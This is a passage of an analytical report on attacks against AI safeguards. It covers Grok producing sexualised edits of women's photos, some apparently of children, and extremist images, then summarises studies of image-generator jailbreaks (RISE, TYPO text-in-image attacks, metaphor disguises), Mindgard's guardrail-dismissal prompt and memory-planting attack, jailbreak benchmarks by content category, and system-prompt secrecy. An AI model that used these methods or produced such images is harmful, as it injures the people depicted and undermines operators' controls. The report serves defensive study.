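In late December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok to alter photographs of women so that the women appeared to be wearing very little. Grok posted the results publicly from its own X account.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed about 20,000 images that Grok made for 8,500 users between December 25 and January 1. Just over half showed people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Among these, a manual check found 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal clothing, and some of the children looked younger than five. Another 6% of the sample showed public figures, roughly a third of them politicians. Grok also produced Nazi and Islamic State propaganda.

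A Google model estimated the ages and clothing of the people in the images, and a manual check of 100 images supported its figures on clothing. The sample covered only some of the images, so it can't show the total. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an outside estimate of about 6,700 images of undressed people an hour.

Grok's system prompt was published, but there is little sign that anyone needed to read it. The requests that Bouchaud documents state the desired change without a cover story or disguised wording, and Grok carried them out. Most of the people involved probably learned what Grok would do by seeing its replies to others. About 95% of the messages mentioning Grok were replies to posts, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the original poster.

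One line of Grok's prompt stated that in image requests, the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply someone underage. Salvaggio argues that this could have made the model less likely to apply its rules against sexual images of children, and that mentioning the words at all might have drawn the model's attention to them. Both effects are plausible, but testing them would require running the same requests with and without the line.

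The line can't explain most of what happened, though. It concerns the age of the person depicted, and most of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed people who looked like adults. It also doesn't cover extremist flags. Weak filtering explains all of these cases. Bouchaud concludes that xAI was not filtering requests adequately, since some users asked for terrorist symbols by name. Salvaggio points out that Grok already labelled some pictures as unsuitable for work and hid them behind a click. The company could therefore detect at least some of this material, and chose to publish it with a label.

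X's safety team responded that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This held users responsible but did not change the pipeline. Most of the images were still online when Bouchaud collected the data on January 2.

### Attacks on current image models

Image generators from companies with stricter filters are harder to attack, though how much harder depends on who judges the pictures. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) re-ran several published attacks on image generators and had people check the results. SneakyPrompt (2023), PGJ (2024) and MACPrompt (2026) each succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on the older open models for which their papers had reported results, but 0% of the time on DALL-E 3.

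The researchers re-ran the earlier attacks themselves, so the original teams might have done better. DALL-E 3's defences may also have improved since those attacks came out. But part of the gap comes from the automatic judges earlier studies used. In a re-run of another attack, RPG-RT, a common nudity detector counted 17 of 33 requests as successful. A stricter judge, which the researchers checked against human labels, found only 3 violating pictures out of 990.

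Kharlapenko and colleagues then built their own attack, RISE. One language model writes general strategies for wording requests, and the same model, in a separate role, turns each strategy into specific requests. A judge scores the pictures, and the system revises the strategies that did best. After 2,500 pictures, it keeps the top five strategies and uses them for another 1,500. Each request gets three tries and counts as a success if at least one picture clearly breaks the rules.

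| Forbidden content | DALL-E 3 | Nano Banana 2 (Google) | GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Self-harm | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Hateful or dehumanising images | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People confirmed every success in the nudity row. The researchers estimated most of the other figures by multiplying the automatic judge's success rate by the share of its positive verdicts that people agreed with in a sample. People also disagreed with one another more about the other categories, for example over whether a red liquid was meant to be blood. For violence and self-harm on DALL-E 3, the researchers had to use a different model to write the requests, so those two figures are not strictly comparable with the rest.

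RISE did not use the targets' system prompts. Its operators supplied only a definition of the forbidden picture and a few one-sentence scenarios. The model writing the strategies also had information about the pipeline's layout, in which one classifier checks the request and another checks the picture. Anyone can get this information from published documents.

In another group of attacks, the attacker asks for text inside the picture. Image generators can now draw posters with whole paragraphs of readable text. If the Harbour Lane assistant won't reveal how a novel ends, a customer could ask for a bookmark with the ending printed on it. A classifier for nudity and blood would not flag the bookmark.

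Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TY=>0*, sent each of 400 harmful requests to one of Google's image models twice, asking once for a written answer and once for a picture containing the text. The share of requests the model fulfilled was 43.8 percentage points higher, on average, when they asked for a picture. Their full attack, TYPO, searches for combinations of wording and visual layout that get past the filters. It succeeded between 91% and 97% of the time on GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite.

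*Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar attack, ETCH, had an average success rate of 65.57% across seven models. The rate was highest on Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0, at 82% and 91% on two sets of requests, and lowest on two older OpenAI models, at 42% to 58%. On Nano Banana Pro, which both studies tested, ETCH succeeded about 69% of the time and TYPO about 95%. But ETCH revised each request at most twice, while TYPO could search for longer, so the difference doesn't show that TYPO's approach is better.

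Neither attacker knew the filters' rules or how the target system worked internally. TYPO's success rates on GPT-Image-2 were 95% and 97% on its two sets of requests, so reading a system prompt could have added at most 5 points. RISE had far more room to improve, with a 3.3% success rate for nudity on the same model, but the main obstacles were probably classifiers and training, so reading a system prompt might not have helped much.

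All three teams attacked the models through developer interfaces, so they may not have had to get past a chat assistant's system prompt. OpenAI noted in 2023 that DALL-E 3's safeguards sometimes differed between ChatGPT and the developer interface. The success rates therefore don't necessarily apply to attacks made through a chat window.

Knowing what kind of defence is running can matter more than knowing its wording. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* that most earlier attacks implicitly assumed the attacker knew the kind of defence. Their own attack, MJA, does not. It describes forbidden content indirectly, as a player describes a word in the party game Taboo. Their harmless example describes an aeroplane as "a flying steel giant that carries many people."

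MJA was compared with several older attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator, under different defences. Ring-A-Bell, an attack designed for generators whose makers have suppressed certain concepts, succeeded 88% of the time against one concept-suppression defence but only 5% of the time against a classifier that checks requests. MJA succeeded 74% and 82% of the time, respectively. An attacker who knew that the first defence was running could therefore have gained 14 percentage points by choosing Ring-A-Bell over MJA, but one who wrongly assumed this and faced the classifier would have lost 77. These figures come from an automatic judge and an old model, so they are better evidence of how the attacks compare than of how well either would work today.

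None of these studies gave some attackers an image system's prompt and withheld it from others. To run that comparison, researchers would need to record which stage stopped each request, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3. Without that record, they could miss the effect of knowing the prompt. Attackers who knew it might get far more forbidden descriptions past the language model, but the overall success rate would barely change if the image classifier caught the pictures.

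### Mindgard's findings

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had jailbroken ChatGPT by changing a few words in a popular prompt that people were sharing for fun. According to the report, as republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, the altered prompt didn't specify a subject, but it led ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.4, to produce gruesome and sometimes sexualised pictures.

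Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* describes the altered prompt as an open-ended request that told the model its guardrails no longer applied. An attacker can write such a request without knowing what the guardrails are. The same prompt worked on other companies' models, which suggests it didn't depend on the details of OpenAI's system prompt.

OpenAI's first fix was to add more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures, according to a summary of the BBC's report by Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site. Mindgard suspects that OpenAI had added a simple classifier for that type of prompt without changing the model's underlying tendency to produce such pictures.

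One of the other models was Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard's researchers said the jailbreak still worked on Grok in July and provided a video of it. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true, since image generators don't respond the same way every time, but without a count of attempts we can't tell how often the jailbreak worked. None of the reports on the ChatGPT jailbreak gives a success rate either.

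An earlier Mindgard attack used the system prompt of a different image generator from the one it targeted. *Bypassing Image Safeguards in ChatGPT* (February 2026) describes how researchers extracted the prompt from Google's Nano Banana and planted it in ChatGPT's saved memory, after which ChatGPT forwarded requests for nude images that it would normally have refused.

Google's text was useful here because it sounded like a developer giving permission. The researchers weren't looking for a gap in OpenAI's rules, so they could perhaps have written something equally convincing. They didn't report trying, so the case doesn't show whether a genuine prompt works better than an invented one. ChatGPT's image filter still applied, and the researchers needed repeated attempts to get some pictures past it.

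OpenAI told Mindgard that it had fixed a bug behind the attack and that ChatGPT should no longer produce such images. Nairametrics reported that by June the researchers had told the BBC they had found another way to produce nude fakes of real people.

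## Does the risk differ by kind of content, such as instructions for crimes?

Suppose one customer asks the Harbour Lane assistant how a novel ends, and another asks how to forge an author's signature to sell an ordinary copy as a signed one. The rule about endings exists only in the shop's system prompt. The prompt doesn't mention forgery, but forgery is a crime, so refusal training probably covers it.

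Jailbreaks might work more often for one of these requests than for the other, and reading the prompt might not help most with the easier one. For example, jailbreaks might obtain the forgery instructions 20% of the time whether or not the attacker has read the prompt, and the ending 15% of the time without the prompt and 60% with it. Attackers who hadn't read the prompt would then get the forgery instructions more often than the ending, but reading it would help only those who wanted the ending.

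Several studies have measured how jailbreak success varies by kind of content, but there is only indirect evidence on how much knowing the system prompt helps attackers with each kind.

### Jailbreak success by category

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of harmful content. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that publishes standard tests for AI systems. Its researchers tested eight models with downloadable weights, using single-message attacks. The attackers had no access to system prompts, so the results are about jailbreaks in general.

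The researchers started with about 12,000 requests from an existing MLCommons safety test and sent them to 12 models. They kept a request only if at least two models gave an unsafe answer, which suggested that the request could work. In each category, they ranked the remaining requests by how many models had answered safely and kept the top 75. Two people then chose 24 that were short, clear and easy to rewrite as jailbreaks.

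The researchers sent the eight models these 264 requests, both as written and rewritten using 12 known jailbreaking techniques. They left one technique out of the results because of a flaw in the automatic judging.

The judge, a group of language models, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how far it treated the harmful act as acceptable, and again for how much practical help it gave. In most categories, a 2 on either scale made the answer unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only practical help counted. These were the results, with the largest increases at the top:

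| Content | Change in points | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | +15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | +14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | +11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | +9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | +9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | +8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
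| Defamation | +8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | +4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | +2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | +1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| Overall | +7.57 | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Jailbreaks made unsafe answers about violent crime more than ten times as common, and unsafe answers about non-violent crime a little more than twice as common. But non-violent crime still had the higher rate of unsafe answers under attack. That rate is more useful for estimating how likely an attacker is to get instructions, while the increase is more useful for judging how well a model's refusals withstand jailbreaks.

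Jailbreaking also made the categories more alike, narrowing the range of rates from almost 19 points for plain requests to only 8. Maple and colleagues explain that models very reliably refuse some plainly stated requests, such as those about violence. Disguising a request so that the model doesn't recognise it can therefore remove more refusals in those categories.

The tenfold increase for violent crime depends on very few answers. Each category had 192 answers to plain requests (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% rate for violent crime represents three unsafe answers. Two more would have reduced the increase from more than tenfold to about sixfold.

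The selection of requests also affected the starting rates. Every request had received an unsafe answer from at least two of the 12 screening models (about 17%), yet the starting rate for violent crime in the main test was below 2%. The main test used a different set of models, which may explain much of the drop. Some unsafe answers in the screening may also have been flukes or mistakes by the judge.

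When the researchers compared the judge with human labels, they found that it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. Its false alarm rate must have been lower in the main test, where it flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks. At a rate of 37.9%, it would have flagged more than that even if every answer had been safe. We therefore can't use these error rates to correct the table, and differences of a few points between categories may not mean much.

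### When confusion looks like safety

Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Jailbreaks also produced fewer unsafe answers in the sexual content category. The models may have detected the jailbreaks and refused them, or misinterpreted what the attacker wanted, or the judge may have missed unsafe material in oddly formatted answers.

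Suppose a Harbour Lane customer uses a cipher to ask about an ending. If the model can't read the cipher, it may reply with a paragraph about puzzles. A judge would count this answer as safe because it contains no spoiler, even though the spoiler rule didn't cause the model to withhold one.

The rate of unsafe answers is roughly

m × c

where m is the chance that the model understands the disguised request, and c is the chance that it complies once it understands. Suppose a model understands 30% of disguised requests in one category and complies with 60% of those. In another, it understands 90% and complies with 20%. Both categories have an unsafe rate of 18%. A more capable model that understood 90% of the requests in both categories, and was no more cautious, would have a rate of 54% in one and still 18% in the other.

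How well a model understands a disguised request could easily vary by kind of content, even when the technique is the same. For example, a scrambled request full of chemical names is probably harder to decode than a scrambled insult.

The results by type of attack are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Role-play and ready-made templates had an average unsafe rate of 35.7%, and attacks that request an answer in a structured format averaged 32.8%. Encoded text, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues think the rate for encoded text may be low because the models failed to understand it.

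Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the three models that did better under attack, since all of them were among the larger ones. The three smaller models' unsafe rates rose under attack by about 21 points on average. The larger models may have learned to spot well-known jailbreaks. Researchers could test this by sending harmless questions in the same disguises. If a model can't name the capital of France when asked in a cipher, its failure to explain a crime in that cipher is weak evidence that it is safe.

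### No fixed ranking of categories

The categories that jailbreaks get through most easily also depend on the model. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) tested automatically written jailbreaks that hide a harmful request inside a story. The test set had 200 requests, including 72 about hacking and 27 about physical harm:

| Model | Hacking | Physical harm and violence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 93.1% | 55.6% |
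| Llama 3 | 88.9% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 25.0% | 40.7% |

On GPT-OSS, the attack succeeded with 67 of the 72 hacking requests and 15 of the 27 requests about physical harm, a difference too large to be chance. On Gemini 2.5, it succeeded less often with hacking requests (18 of 72) than with physical harm requests (11 of 27). That difference could be chance, but Gemini clearly lacked the other models' particular weakness on hacking.

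The risk of each category varies just as much between image models. The RISE attack succeeded least often with self-harm content on DALL-E 3, but most often with it on Google's Nano Banana 2.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), where AI models did the jailbreaking, cybercrime accounted for the largest share of answers with the highest harm score, ahead of drugs, poisons, weapons and explosives. So models are fairly often easier to jailbreak for hacking than for violence or weapons, but not always. Developers have to test each model to find out which crimes it will help with.

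### The missing experiment

None of these results shows whether knowing the system prompt helps attackers more with some categories of forbidden content, such as instructions for crimes, than with others. To find out, researchers would have to run the comparison of informed and uninformed attackers described earlier separately for each category. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

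The experiment would have to be fairly large. If reading the prompt raised an attack's success rate from 15% to 20% in one category, researchers would need about 900 independent attempts with the prompt and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing 11 categories would take nearly 20,000 attempts.

AI companies already run part of this experiment when they test a model with and without its system prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. However, such tests don't vary what the attacker knows.

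### What recovered prompts forbid

One might try to work out where the prompt matters from the topics that system prompts mention. Zheng and colleagues counted these in 46 prompts that JustAsk had recovered, 41 from commercial models and five from Claude Code and its subagents:

| Topic the prompt forbids | Share of recovered prompts |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 83% |
| Privacy violations | 78% |
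| Violence or physical harm | 63% |
| Self-harm or suicide | 48% |
| Malware or cyberattacks | 46% |
| Fraud or impersonation | 37% |
| Sexual abuse of children | 20% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that many companies lack comprehensive safety policies because fewer than half of the prompts explicitly forbid help with malware or fraud. But malware and fraud are usually illegal, so a prompt that forbids illegal activity covers most of both without naming them. Companies whose prompts don't mention sexual material about children almost certainly don't permit it either. Zheng and colleagues suspect they undercounted this topic because prompts use different terms for it.

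The 46 texts also probably weren't all real system prompts. Most of JustAsk's recoveries were vague paraphrases that a model could have produced from its training alone, and Zheng and colleagues graded 28 of the 41 texts from commercial models as weak. Of the 46 texts, 38 (83%) forbade illegal activity. Only eight didn't, so at least 20 of the 28 weak texts are among those 38. The table may therefore reflect descriptions that models learned in training rather than what developers wrote.

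A model's description of its own rules can also be wrong. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compared models' stated policies with their behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it complied with one. OpenAI's o4-mini refused to describe its policy in 13 of 45 categories.

Even an accurate count wouldn't measure the risk from prompt-aware attacks. A prompt may omit fraud because the developer forgot it or is relying on refusal training, and a rule against fraud may stop many requests or none. Zheng and colleagues didn't use the recovered prompts to attempt jailbreaks on these topics, so the table doesn't show which rules would be useful for an attacker to read.

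### Where the prompt is the only barrier

We can still reason about where knowing the prompt should help most. Let b be an attack's success rate when the system prompt has no rule against the forbidden content, and u its rate when the prompt has such a rule but the attacker hasn't read it. The rule then reduces the attack's success by

b − u

An attacker who reads the rule and finds a way to cancel it completely brings the success rate back to b. If reading the rule helps only with cancelling it, reading it can add at most b − u. This limit is usually lower than the 100% − u given earlier, because refusal training and filters still work after the attacker has cancelled the rule.

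Without the spoiler rule, the Harbour Lane assistant might reveal an ending 95% of the time. If the rule reduces this to 25% for customers who haven't read it, reading it could raise the rate by up to 70 percentage points. Suppose the shop also adds a rule against helping with forgery, which the model already refuses to do in most cases. If jailbreaks succeed 20% of the time without this rule and 18% with it, reading it could raise the rate by at most 2 points.

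Knowing the system prompt probably helps an attacker most against business rules, topic limits, and some rules about named people or artistic styles, because often only the prompt enforces them. It probably helps least against rules about weapons and serious crime, which refusal training and separate classifiers also enforce.

The evidence on business rules mostly supports this. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 took forbidden actions in 98.5% of threat episodes when its prompt left out the company's policy, and in 14.8% when the prompt included it. Nearly all of the agent's restraint came from the prompt, so an attacker who could cancel the policy might raise the rate by up to about 84 percentage points. But the comparison changed only whether the agent was given the policy, so it doesn't show how much of that increase a real attacker could achieve.

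In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tested attackers who knew the rules. They had GPT-4.1 write 300 policies for businesses in 30 industries, and selected 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. A typical policy might tell a school's assistant not to edit students' essays. A standard moderation model, trained to detect things like violence and abuse, flagged at most 0.4% of the answers to forbidden requests, so general-purpose filters are unlikely to help much if a model breaks a rule of this kind.

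In the attack, one language model read a rule and planned up to five strategies for breaking it. Another carried out each strategy in a conversation of up to seven turns. The table gives the share of clear violations. In the last column, a rule counts as broken if any of the strategies worked:

| Model | Plain request, no policy in prompt | Plain request, policy in prompt | Planned attack, policy in prompt |
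|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.2% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3% | 1.8% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0% | 1.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% | 1.8% | 84.4% |

The figures for planned attacks partly reflect the number of tries. If the five strategies were independent, GPT-4o's overall rate of 25.1% would mean that each worked about 6% of the time. The corresponding figure for Qwen3 8B is 31%. Varshney and colleagues didn't test an attacker who was unaware of the rule, so we can't tell how much knowing the rule helped. Their judge agreed only moderately with human graders, who noticed that some supposed violations had little to do with the rule.

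In the no-policy column, models that hadn't been told the rules clearly broke them in only 10% to 19% of answers, or 38% to 65% counting borderline cases. This complicates the inference, because the prompt wasn't the only barrier for some of these rules. A model might avoid giving firm legal advice, for example, whether or not a law firm tells it to. The rules in *AgentPolicyForge* were evidently different, since the agent broke them almost every time it didn't have the policy.

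The planned attacks also succeeded more often than plain requests did without the policy. This doesn't contradict the limit of b − u, because b and u must come from the same attack, and a persistent attacker would probably have outperformed plain requests without the policy too.

The airline experiment by Nakash and colleagues, described earlier, came closer to comparing informed and uninformed attackers. Their attacker that read the policy succeeded in 70% of conversations, while emotional appeals succeeded in 50%. The well-known "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, which tells a model to play a character without restrictions, succeeded in only 35%, less often than plain requests.

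The jailbreak's poor result makes sense if people designed it to defeat refusal training. An airline agent has no trained aversion to changing a ticket, so asking it to play a character without restrictions adds little, whereas a false claim to have bought insurance addresses the actual rule. But the informed attacker also used several models to plan its conversations, which must account for some of its advantage. To show that the attacker's knowledge matters more for business rules than for crime, the researchers would have needed to also test the same attackers on requests for criminal instructions.

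### Six inferences from a photograph

A rule in the system prompt also doesn't necessarily work. Wu and colleagues tested this on LLaVA, an open image-reading model, using 170 photographs of people. They asked it to infer six kinds of personal information, such as religion or mental state, and judged the answers by hand. They ran the test with an ordinary system prompt, then with a safety prompt instructing the model to refuse all such inferences about real people.

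The table gives success rates for two sizes of LLaVA. Both are 4-bit versions, which store the model's weights less precisely to save memory.

| Information | Smaller model, ordinary prompt | Smaller model, safety prompt | Larger model, ordinary prompt | Larger model, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 93% | 38% | 97% | 0% |
| Religion | 38% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Politics | 5% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
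| Personality | 97% | 93% | 71% | 0% |
| Mental state | 100% | 93% | 97% | 11% |
| Education | 100% | 11% | 7% | 0% |

On the smaller model, the same prompt reduced inferences about education by 89 points but inferences about personality by only 4. An attacker who knew how to cancel the prompt could therefore get many more inferences about education but almost no more about personality, because the model was already giving the personality answers with the prompt in place.

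You couldn't predict this difference from the prompt, which forbids all six inferences, or from the larger model, where the prompt stopped every inference about personality. The precision of the weights also mattered. On an 8-bit version of the smaller model, the safety prompt reduced inferences about education from 97% to 43%, instead of to 11%.

These were plain requests, not attacks written using the safety prompt. The experiment therefore measures how much protection the prompt gave, not how much of it an attacker who knew the prompt could undo. It also shows that getting past a rule that only the prompt enforces may not need an attack. If the model mostly ignores the rule, as the smaller LLaVA did for mental state, the attacker can just ask, much as Grok's users did when they wanted altered photographs of women.

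### Serious content that depends on the prompt

A system prompt can also matter a great deal for serious content. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two closely related models, Anthropic found that some of their responses about suicide and self-harm had worsened and that some areas of child safety could be improved. It largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt on claude.ai while it worked on a training fix for later models.

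Anthropic publishes the core prompts for claude.ai, so until that fix arrived, users could read some of the text that provided protection in two of the most sensitive categories. This counts against the idea that prompts matter least where the stakes are highest. It doesn't show that anyone used the text to bypass the protection, and Anthropic may have had other safeguards.

Hacking is a more general problem for the inference, because the same request can be lawful or criminal. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a request to stop a network monitor from raising alerts about after-hours transfers to certain addresses. An administrator might want this for nightly backups, and a thief might want it to copy data unnoticed. Of three sample policies in the paper, one allows the request and two refuse it.

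A security company and a children's homework service need different answers to the same request, so refusal training can't settle such cases for every customer. The developer has to settle them in the system prompt, which makes the prompt useful to an attacker. For example, the security policy that Zheng and colleagues extracted from Claude Code allows authorised security testing and hacking competitions but not destructive techniques. An attacker who reads it learns which activities to claim, and the model usually can't check the claim.

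Fraud has the same problem. A bank's assistant might write sample scam emails so that staff can practise spotting them, and its system prompt might allow this for anyone preparing a training session. A fraudster who read the prompt could claim to be preparing one, and the resulting email would be just as useful for defrauding the bank's customers.

In cases like these, reading the prompt could add more than b − u. Suppose the bank's model writes a scam email for 30% of vague requests, with or without the clause about training, but for 80% of requests that mention a training session. The clause stops no attacks, so b − u is zero, but a fraudster who reads it and learns to mention training raises their success rate by 50 percentage points. The limit applies only to prompts that restrict a model, and many prompts also give permission.

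An attacker may be able to learn about such exceptions without the system prompt. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* includes GPT-4.1's description of its own surveillance policy, which is to refuse except for educational, legal and professional security purposes. According to that description, the framing of a request also affects the model's decision. If the description was accurate, asking the model about its policy could be as useful as extracting a prompt.

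Even for ambiguous requests, reading the system prompt may not help an attacker much if something outside the model also checks the requests. Anthropic trains separate classifiers for Fable 5 to sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A false claim of authorisation might work on the model but still fail to get the request past the classifiers. The classifiers also sometimes block the work of honest security researchers.

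Minor rules can also have protection outside the prompt. When Nakash and colleagues gave a shop's agent a tool for verifying customers' identities, their informed attacker rarely succeeded against GPT-4o. In DALL-E 3, a classifier backed up the prompt's rule about public figures, but the rule about long-dead artists may have had no such backup. The number of working barriers outside the prompt seems a better guide to what an attacker gains than the seriousness of the content.

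Suppose Harbour Lane starts selling rare books and adds a sentence to its system prompt that lets the assistant explain to collectors how experts recognise a fake signature. If the forger reads that sentence, he or she would know to pose as a collector, and could learn from the assistant's answers which mistakes to avoid.

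## Should developers keep system prompts secret?

Harbour Lane could try to keep the forger from reading the sentence about collectors by leaving the prompt unpublished, telling the assistant never to repeat it, and blocking replies that quote it. The argument against relying on these measures is that they often fail, but they may still be worth using because attacks take more effort even when the measures fail. Some developers publish their prompts instead.

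### OWASP's advice

According to OWASP's 2025 entry on leaked system prompts, a prompt might reveal sensitive details such as passwords or the type of database, internal rules, filtering criteria, and user permissions. In one example, a bank chatbot's prompt sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit could exceed it. But knowing the limit helps the attacker only if the chatbot enforces it. If the bank's payment software enforces it instead, the bank doesn't need to keep the limit secret.

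OWASP says that a system prompt is not a secret, but in the same entry it describes internal rules as information that developers should keep confidential. These statements are compatible if developers may keep a prompt private but shouldn't rely on it staying private.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list in August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security company Invicti, the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and anything else the model reads but the user doesn't see. Developers should "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". The new edition treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and its severity ranges from informational to critical.

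The entry ranks eighth of ten. OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 recorded incidents, so the rank mostly reflects expert opinion rather than measured harm from leaked prompts.

People who accept this advice still see some use in disclosing less. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide to the entry, recommends keeping hints about user roles out of tool descriptions. It also recommends limiting how fast anyone can send requests, which gives the developer time to notice probing.

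Zhang and Ippolito reached much the same conclusion as OWASP in a 2023 study, first released under the title *Prompts Should not be Seen as Secrets*. They found that simple queries recovered the prompts of many different models, so attackers can easily defeat a defense that depends on keeping the prompt secret.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The general idea is much older than language models. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not need to be secret, so that the enemy could capture it without causing trouble. Another was that the correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

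Suppose an army encrypts messages by replacing each letter with one further along the alphabet, and a keyword serves as the key that sets the distances. Every signaller's manual describes the method, so the enemy will sooner or later get a copy, and changing the method means retraining everyone. If the enemy learns the keyword, the army can pick another the next morning. Modern ciphers also keep only the key secret. Anyone can read how the AES cipher works, and its key is a random number.

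A system prompt looks more like a cipher's manual than its keyword. It describes how the assistant works, it is usually the same for every customer, and rewriting it takes thought. Even its exact wording is a poor match for a key. Plenty of jailbreaks work without the prompt, whereas no one can read a message in a good cipher without the key. A key also never has to show in anyone's behaviour, but the assistant can't follow the spoiler rule without refusing people, and customers learn something about the rule from each refusal. If the prompt leaks, rewording it doesn't lock the attacker out, because the new version still makes an exception for teachers.

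A developer could put a real key in the prompt, such as a password that unlocks endings. The most recent flagship models did well at protecting a random code from Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' agent. But the password would then be in the prompt of a model that talks to the people trying to get it, which is how many Tensor Trust players lost their access codes. The closest thing to a proper key at Harbour Lane would be a teacher's password for a school account, which the login software checks without passing it to the model.

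Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if attackers learn its design, but it doesn't require anyone to publish that design. A government can still keep the design of a secure cipher secret. Publishing a weak design also doesn't make it strong. AES is safe to publish because its security doesn't depend on keeping the algorithm secret, but a rule enforced only by a system prompt may well work less often once attackers have read it. By Kerckhoffs's standard, that rule was badly protected from the start, but a developer may have no better way to enforce it.

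### How much secrecy costs an attacker

Defenders of secrecy don't need to claim that a prompt will stay hidden forever. Suppose an attacker needs K messages on average to jailbreak an assistant without knowing its prompt, k messages after reading it, and E messages to extract it. If the developer publishes the prompt, the attack costs k messages. If not, the attacker can either work without the prompt, for K, or extract it first, for E + k, and will choose the cheaper option. When reading the prompt helps at all, secrecy therefore adds

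min(K − k, E)

messages to the attack. With K = 30, k = 5 and E = 5, secrecy adds five messages. If the developer makes extraction harder and E rises to 20, it adds 20. Beyond 25, further protection adds nothing, because the attacker will no longer bother to extract the prompt.

Once someone posts an extracted prompt online, E falls to almost nothing for everyone else. Secrecy therefore does little for a famous product like Claude Code, whose prompt was public within hours of a model's launch. It may do more for a bookshop whose prompt nobody has posted, although a bookshop also has fewer attackers.

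Extra messages also give the operator more chances to notice an attack. Nayan and colleagues built a detector, AdvGuard, that first scores each message separately for signs of extraction. It then links messages in the same session that have similar meanings, and a classifier examines the pattern of links, because an attacker who keeps rephrasing one request produces a different pattern from a customer who moves between topics.

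In tests on mixed traffic, AdvGuard caught at least 91% of extraction attempts and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. With AdvGuard in place, two attacks that revise their queries after each response extracted exact copies of the prompt at most 1% of the time. The researchers note that this doesn't prove confidentiality, and they excluded attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

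Even a low rate of false alarms could be a problem for a shop. If one message in a thousand came from an attacker, a shop with a 3.4% false alarm rate would block about 34 innocent messages for every hostile one it received.

Developers also keep system prompts secret for commercial reasons. Every leaked prompt that Yang and colleagues examined contained enough of the application's logic for someone to reconstruct or clone the application. When the researchers reported the leaks, Alibaba and Baidu classified them as vulnerabilities of medium severity and paid bounties. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but its public policy is that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty because they aren't separate bugs it can fix directly.

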